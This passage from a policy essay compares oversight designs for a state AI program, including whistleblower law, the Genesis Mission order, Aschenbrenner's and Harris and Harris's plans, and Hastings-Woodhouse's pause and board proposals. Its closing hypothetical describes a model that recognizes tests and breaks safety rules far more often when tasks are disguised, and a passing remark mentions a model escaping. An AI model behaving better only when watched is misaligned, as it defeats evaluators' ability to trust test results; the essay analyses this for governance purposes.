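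Nuclear workers have stronger legal protection. Federal law has protected nuclear plant employees who report safety hazards since 1978, and in 1992 Congress extended this protection to many contractors at the government's weapons sites.

A state AI program could make it safer for some researchers to raise concerns and riskier for others. Federal law protects most federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the danger breaks no law. If the information is classified, they can report it to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. So an engineer at a civilian department might have more protection than one at a private lab. But that law excludes the intelligence agencies, whose staff and contractors have a separate route through an inspector general to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of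 national intelligence withheld one such complaint from the committees for weeks after the legal deadline.

An engineer who gives classified information to a newspaper risks prison, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense. Agencies may no longer withdraw a clearance to punish an employee for a lawful report. An employee who thinks an agency has done this can eventually ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the head of the agency. Oppenheimer would have had more rights under these rules, but Strauss could still have made the final decision.

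### What evidence would settle the matter

As with secrecy, the famous cases are a biased sample, because few people remember objections that proved wrong or led to a quiet repair. A fair comparison would need a record of every formal safety objection in a program, with its date, the response and the outcome. An inspector general could keep this record even in a secret program and publish the totals.

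The case for giving experts the authority to order a stop would be much weaker if most of the objections that leaders overruled turned out to be mistaken, but if many were right, it would be hard to defend a design that gives experts only a hearing. The register should also follow the objectors for several years and compare their promotions, budgets and clearances with those of colleagues who did not object, because a program can punish people without dismissing them.

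For AI labs, the most useful evidence would be a halt before any accident. OpenAI has shown that it can pause after a model escapes, but it would be more impressive if a lab stopped an important training run because one of its researchers objected, while a rival was about to release a better model and no reporters were asking questions.

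## What current plans for a state AI program provide for

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025, is a platform for science, not a project to build AGI. Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked both that project and Apollo in a Department of Energy announcement. Plans for a government AGI project exist, but none has been put into practice.

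### The Genesis Mission

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models so that researchers can test ideas faster. The department also trains models under the order, but for particular sciences. The aim is to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

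The official vocabulary suggests a more ambitious program because an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The department's first "SI supercomputer" is therefore an AI supercomputer. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* calls Genesis the flagship "SI-for-Science" initiative, which is a fair description.

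The secretary of energy is responsible for the Genesis Mission, while the president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the director is Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science. The mission has a short chain of command inside an ordinary department and no commission.

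By its first anniversary the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). One project applies AI to nuclear plants, from design and licensing to operation. Another will simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in a day.

Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission and that companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and similar help. The Energy Department counts 20 agencies. Both houses of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the mission. He has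 also disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

The order requires the secretary to report to the president once a year, through the science adviser and the budget director. The report must cover the platform's condition, links between laboratories, users and training, research results, partnerships with companies, and any further powers the mission needs. The list does not include accidents or dangerous behavior by a model, and the order does not require any report to Congress. Gil has briefed the relevant committees and given them demonstrations for months, but he has also been asking them for money, and an official seeking funds will mostly show them what works.

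The order's protections are mainly about security. They cover classified information, supply chains, cyberattacks and user vetting. The order does not name anyone to check whether a model is safe, give anyone specific authority to halt one, or set up a channel for staff who object.

Other laws and rules fill part of the gap. The department has an inspector general and a procedure for professional disagreements about safety, and Congress's auditors can examine its spending. The department can also adopt stricter rules than the order requires. These safeguards may be enough for a model of the electric grid. But the order also provides for AI agents that run experiments in robotic laboratories, and biotechnology is one of its priorities. A mistake in this work could do harm well before anyone built AGI.

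### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known prediction of a government AGI project is in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that one would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would not leave superintelligence to a startup once they believed it was close. He expected the labs to merge more or less voluntarily and work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. He also expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

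Aschenbrenner doubted that regulators could keep up. He imagined leaders deciding whether to delay a training run by three months when safety measurements were ambiguous and new intelligence reports indicated that China had stolen the model. He wanted a "sane chain of command" for such decisions but did not design one, and he admitted that hardly anyone had worked on the problem.

He suggested only one specific check, in a footnote. He wrote that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, so this time the Senate should perhaps confirm the key officials. Confirmation would let senators question an official before the work started, but it would not ensure that they heard about a failed test two years later.

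He relied instead on the courts, laws and military traditions that have restrained American governments for centuries. He pointed out that the labs' own governance structures had collapsed the first time anyone tested them. That is a reasonable argument for public control, but courts and legislators can act only on what they know, and the US atomic commission withheld much information from both.

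His forecast could still come true, but as of September 2026 the labs had not merged. That month, the vice president was praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

### America's Superintelligence Project

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, tried to work out the details Aschenbrenner had left open. They drew on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers, constitutional lawyers and former special forces operators.

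Harris and Harris concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to lead any state AGI project, because it knows about supercomputers, security and nuclear weapons. The Genesis Mission's thin safety rules therefore matter more, since an AGI project might begin with the same officials, laboratories and contracts. But an AGI project would be far larger, and Harris and Harris expected it to cost well over $300 billion a year.

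Most of the specialists interviewed for the plan doubted that the government could run the project day to day. Under the plan, private labs would build the models, and officials would closely watch security, control of the models and the chain of command. Investors would share the profits from any models that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for the safety work, because investors have little reason to. But investors would earn more if the project released models sooner, so officials would have to resist pressure to release them too early.

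Separate leaders for strategy, security and control would each have to approve a training run likely to produce weapons-grade abilities before it began. An ombudsman with technical expertise, who would have some authority over the whole project and report directly to its leaders, would assess the risk of losing control of a model. Researchers would have to report problems, and the law would protect them if they contradicted their managers.

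The most useful proposal is probably that overseers talk constantly to the researchers themselves. Dozens of people in labs and government complained to Harris and Harris that the labs' policy teams filter what officials hear. India's Space Commission had the same problem with the Devas satellites because it relied on papers from the department it was supposed to supervise.

Under Harris and Harris's plan, the project must be able to halt after a serious security breach, if control looks too difficult or if oversight is failing, but they don't say who would decide. They also don't say how many people must approve a major decision or how voters would hold the leaders to account. The public version has many redactions, which may hide some of the answers.

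Two of their other recommendations would make oversight harder. They want Congress to provide money that stays available until the project spends it, so that a budget dispute cannot freeze the work. They admit that this would take some power from Congress, and yearly votes were one of the Joint Committee's best tools for overseeing the atomic program. They also want the project to take part from the beginning in offensive operations against rivals. Officials could then cite military secrecy to withhold almost anything, even though the plan promises as much transparency as possible.

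### Seven safety features

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes seven features to make such a project less dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development.

1. Information escalation. Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Their reports go to a board, officials in the executive branch, internal auditors and a risk team. Urgent warnings use a channel like CRITIC, an American intelligence system. In its first year of operation, CRITIC cut the time that critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff can also take a technical objection to a panel outside their own chain of command, and a surrogate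 can represent them if they want to stay anonymous.

2. Pause protocols. Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run by going to one designated person, who keeps away from the model so that it cannot manipulate them. The objector must justify the pause within about an hour, and a longer one needs approval from more senior people. The president can also order a halt. Before major steps, such as using a new model inside the project, the developers must present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the step is safe.

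3. Board oversight. Congress gives a board of civilian technical experts the legal authority to approve or forbid large training runs and some uses of the finished models. The most serious decisions need a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing members as the government does for its nuclear weapons safety board, with a presidential nomination, a Senate vote and no more than three of five seats for one party.

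4. Audit and risk monitoring. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. A separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe before each major step. Its members do not manage the risks themselves, so they have less reason to prefer a low number.

5. A geopolitics division. Analysts track China's progress and plan for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, the theft of a model and an attempted coup by people inside the project. They work separately from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

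6. A verification project. A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a future treaty on AI, such as controls built into chips. Its staff would need less strict clearances and could work with foreigners. American and Soviet scientists cooperated in a similar way in 1988, when they tested methods of monitoring nuclear explosions.

7. A plan for automated research. The board limits how much authority AI systems receive and how far they may speed up the project's research. If they made the work 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

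Giving junior staff the power to pause would correct a weakness in nearly all the historical programs, where engineers could object but not stop anything. But a spy could also use that power to delay the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of that risk and limits it by requiring senior approval for long pauses. She also offers a more cautious alternative, in which staff could only request a pause and auditors or the risk team would have to consider the request quickly.

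The board would be less independent now than when she designed it, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss members who voted to stop a training run. Her supermajority rule would still make such dismissals less useful to the president.

She also admits that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that developers cannot yet write a complete safety case for models much stronger than today's. Under her rules, the project would therefore have to pause, perhaps for longer than a government racing China would accept.

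Her plan covers Congress in less detail. Legislators would create the board and confirm its members, but she does not require anyone to tell them directly about a dangerous result. They might have to wait for an inspector general's report, which normally comes twice a year.

### Calls to nationalize the labs

The calls for nationalization in the autumn of 2026 were mainly about ownership. When Ackerman argued for public ownership of AI companies in October, many readers thought he wanted a bailout. One reader pointed out to him that France paid industry huge sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026) corrected the misreading three days after his original argument in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, writing that the owners should get nothing and proposing to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

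His legal route looks doubtful. The Defense Production Act lets the government make companies accept and prioritize defense contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that officials might use it to take so much of the country's computing power that private labs could no longer train frontier models, though experts dispute this. Confiscation would go much further, and the Constitution requires just compensation for property the government takes. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

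The Trump administration has considered a much milder plan, in which the government would hold stakes in AI companies. In July, Masnick (2026) wrote that the president planned to discuss such stakes with the companies' heads, and that OpenAI might offer 5 percent, according to reports. A 5 percent stake would not let the government stop a training run. The government would also profit if the company grew faster, which would give it a small dual mandate of its own.

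Ackerman complains that the public cannot see what happens inside the labs. Nationalization would make it clearer who should answer for a disaster, but the public might see even less if the government classified the work. The table omits calls for nationalization because a change of owner does not by itself determine any of the features listed there.

### The plans compared

| Feature | Genesis Mission order | Aschenbrenner | Harris and Harris | Hastings-Woodhouse |
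|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told of a danger | Not covered; the president gets a yearly progress report | Not covered | Staff must report problems; the ombudsman informs project leaders | The board, executive officials, auditors and the risk team |
| Outside inspection | Not covered; general federal audits apply | Not covered | Government overseers who talk directly to researchers | A board with full access, plus inspectors general |
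| Stop authority | Not covered | Left open | Several leaders approve major runs; who orders a halt is left open | Technical staff for a short time; the board; the president |
| Legislative access | Not covered; Congress votes the money | Congress should know of the project; the Senate might confirm officials | Accountability to elected representatives, with the method left open | Senate confirmation and inspector general reports |
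| Protected dissent | Not covered; general federal law applies | Not covered | Protection for researchers who contradict managers | A panel, an anonymous surrogate, an appeal and stronger legal protection |
| Publication | Counts scientific publications; safety findings not covered | Not covered; expects strict secrecy | As much transparency as possible | Inspector general reports without sensitive material |

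None of the four plans gives a legislative committee the right to hear about a dangerous result as soon as the program does. The congressional committees on AI that senators proposed in the autumn of 2026 could fill this gap, but only if Congress also passed a law requiring prompt reports.

### One warning in four programs

Suppose a state program has promised the head of government a new model in three weeks. An evaluator gives the model 1,000 tasks that are obviously a test, and it breaks a safety rule twice. When she disguises the same tasks as routine office work, it breaks the rule 60 times. She concludes that the model recognizes tests and behaves better during them. If she is right, its excellent official scores are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

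Her manager has an innocent explanation, that the disguise made the instructions harder to follow. He also has a quick remedy, training the model on the disguised tasks until it passes. That might solve the problem, or it might teach the model to recognize disguised tests too, and finding out would take two months. So he may recommend keeping the deadline without being dishonest.

In a commission that answers only to the head of government, the evaluator's report goes through her manager to the chairman. The chairman can tell the prime minister that evening, and either of them can stop the model at once. But if the chairman accepts the manager's explanation, the warning probably goes no further. The senior officials on the commission read a summary by the chairman's staff, and the finance member sees nothing unusual in the accounts. An auditor might find the report years later, most likely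 because the model had done some damage.

A commission with a legislative committee has to share the report more widely, because the commissioners receive it and the law requires them to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". They might still argue that a puzzling test result is not worth reporting until they understand it, and three weeks could easily pass. If the committee hears about the result, its staff can ask for the original data and question the evaluator. Either the president or a majority of the commissioners can delay the model. The committee can't order a delay, but it can threaten to cut next year's funding.

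If the commissioners then went ahead, legislators from both parties would know that the commission had ignored a warning. If the commissioners had never passed the warning on, the committee would have to hear of it from a dissenting commissioner or from the evaluator, who would need a legal way to reach the committee. Even an informed committee might do nothing if its members wanted the model as much as the commission did.

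A separate regulator gives the manager less control over the warning. The program must report the result within a day, and an on-site inspector can read the test records even if it does not. The regulator repeats the test on its own computers and can refuse permission to use the model. The inspector would probably notice within days if the program ignored the finding. If the regulator ignored it, an inspector general or a court could still examine its written decision later. These checks work only if the regulator has enough computing power and a president in a hurry does not dismiss its head.

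At an open agency like NASA, the evaluator can take her result to a safety office that does not answer to her manager. The office can insist on more tests, but the administrator can overrule it, as happened before a shuttle launch in 2006. She could also go to NASA's inspector general, whose website offers a hotline and information on whistleblower protection (NASA OIG, 2024). The inspector general also publishes criticism of the agency, including the *2026 Report on NASA's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (NASA OIG, 2026), which identifies five main problems.

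An open agency would have the hardest time hiding an ignored warning for long. Once it published the method and gave outside scientists access to the model, they could run their own disguised tests. But a hotline inquiry or an outside experiment could easily take longer than three weeks, so the public would probably learn of the problem only after people had started using the model.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would give the evaluator more power than she would have in any of these four programs. If training was still under way, she could stop it herself for a short time. If it had finished, the manager would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that the model was safe before anyone in the project used it. Harris and Harris would have the ombudsman take her warning to the project's leaders, who might or might not delay. The Genesis Mission's order gives her no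 special way to raise a warning. She could go to the Energy Department's inspector general or use its procedure for professional disagreements, but neither would automatically move the deadline.
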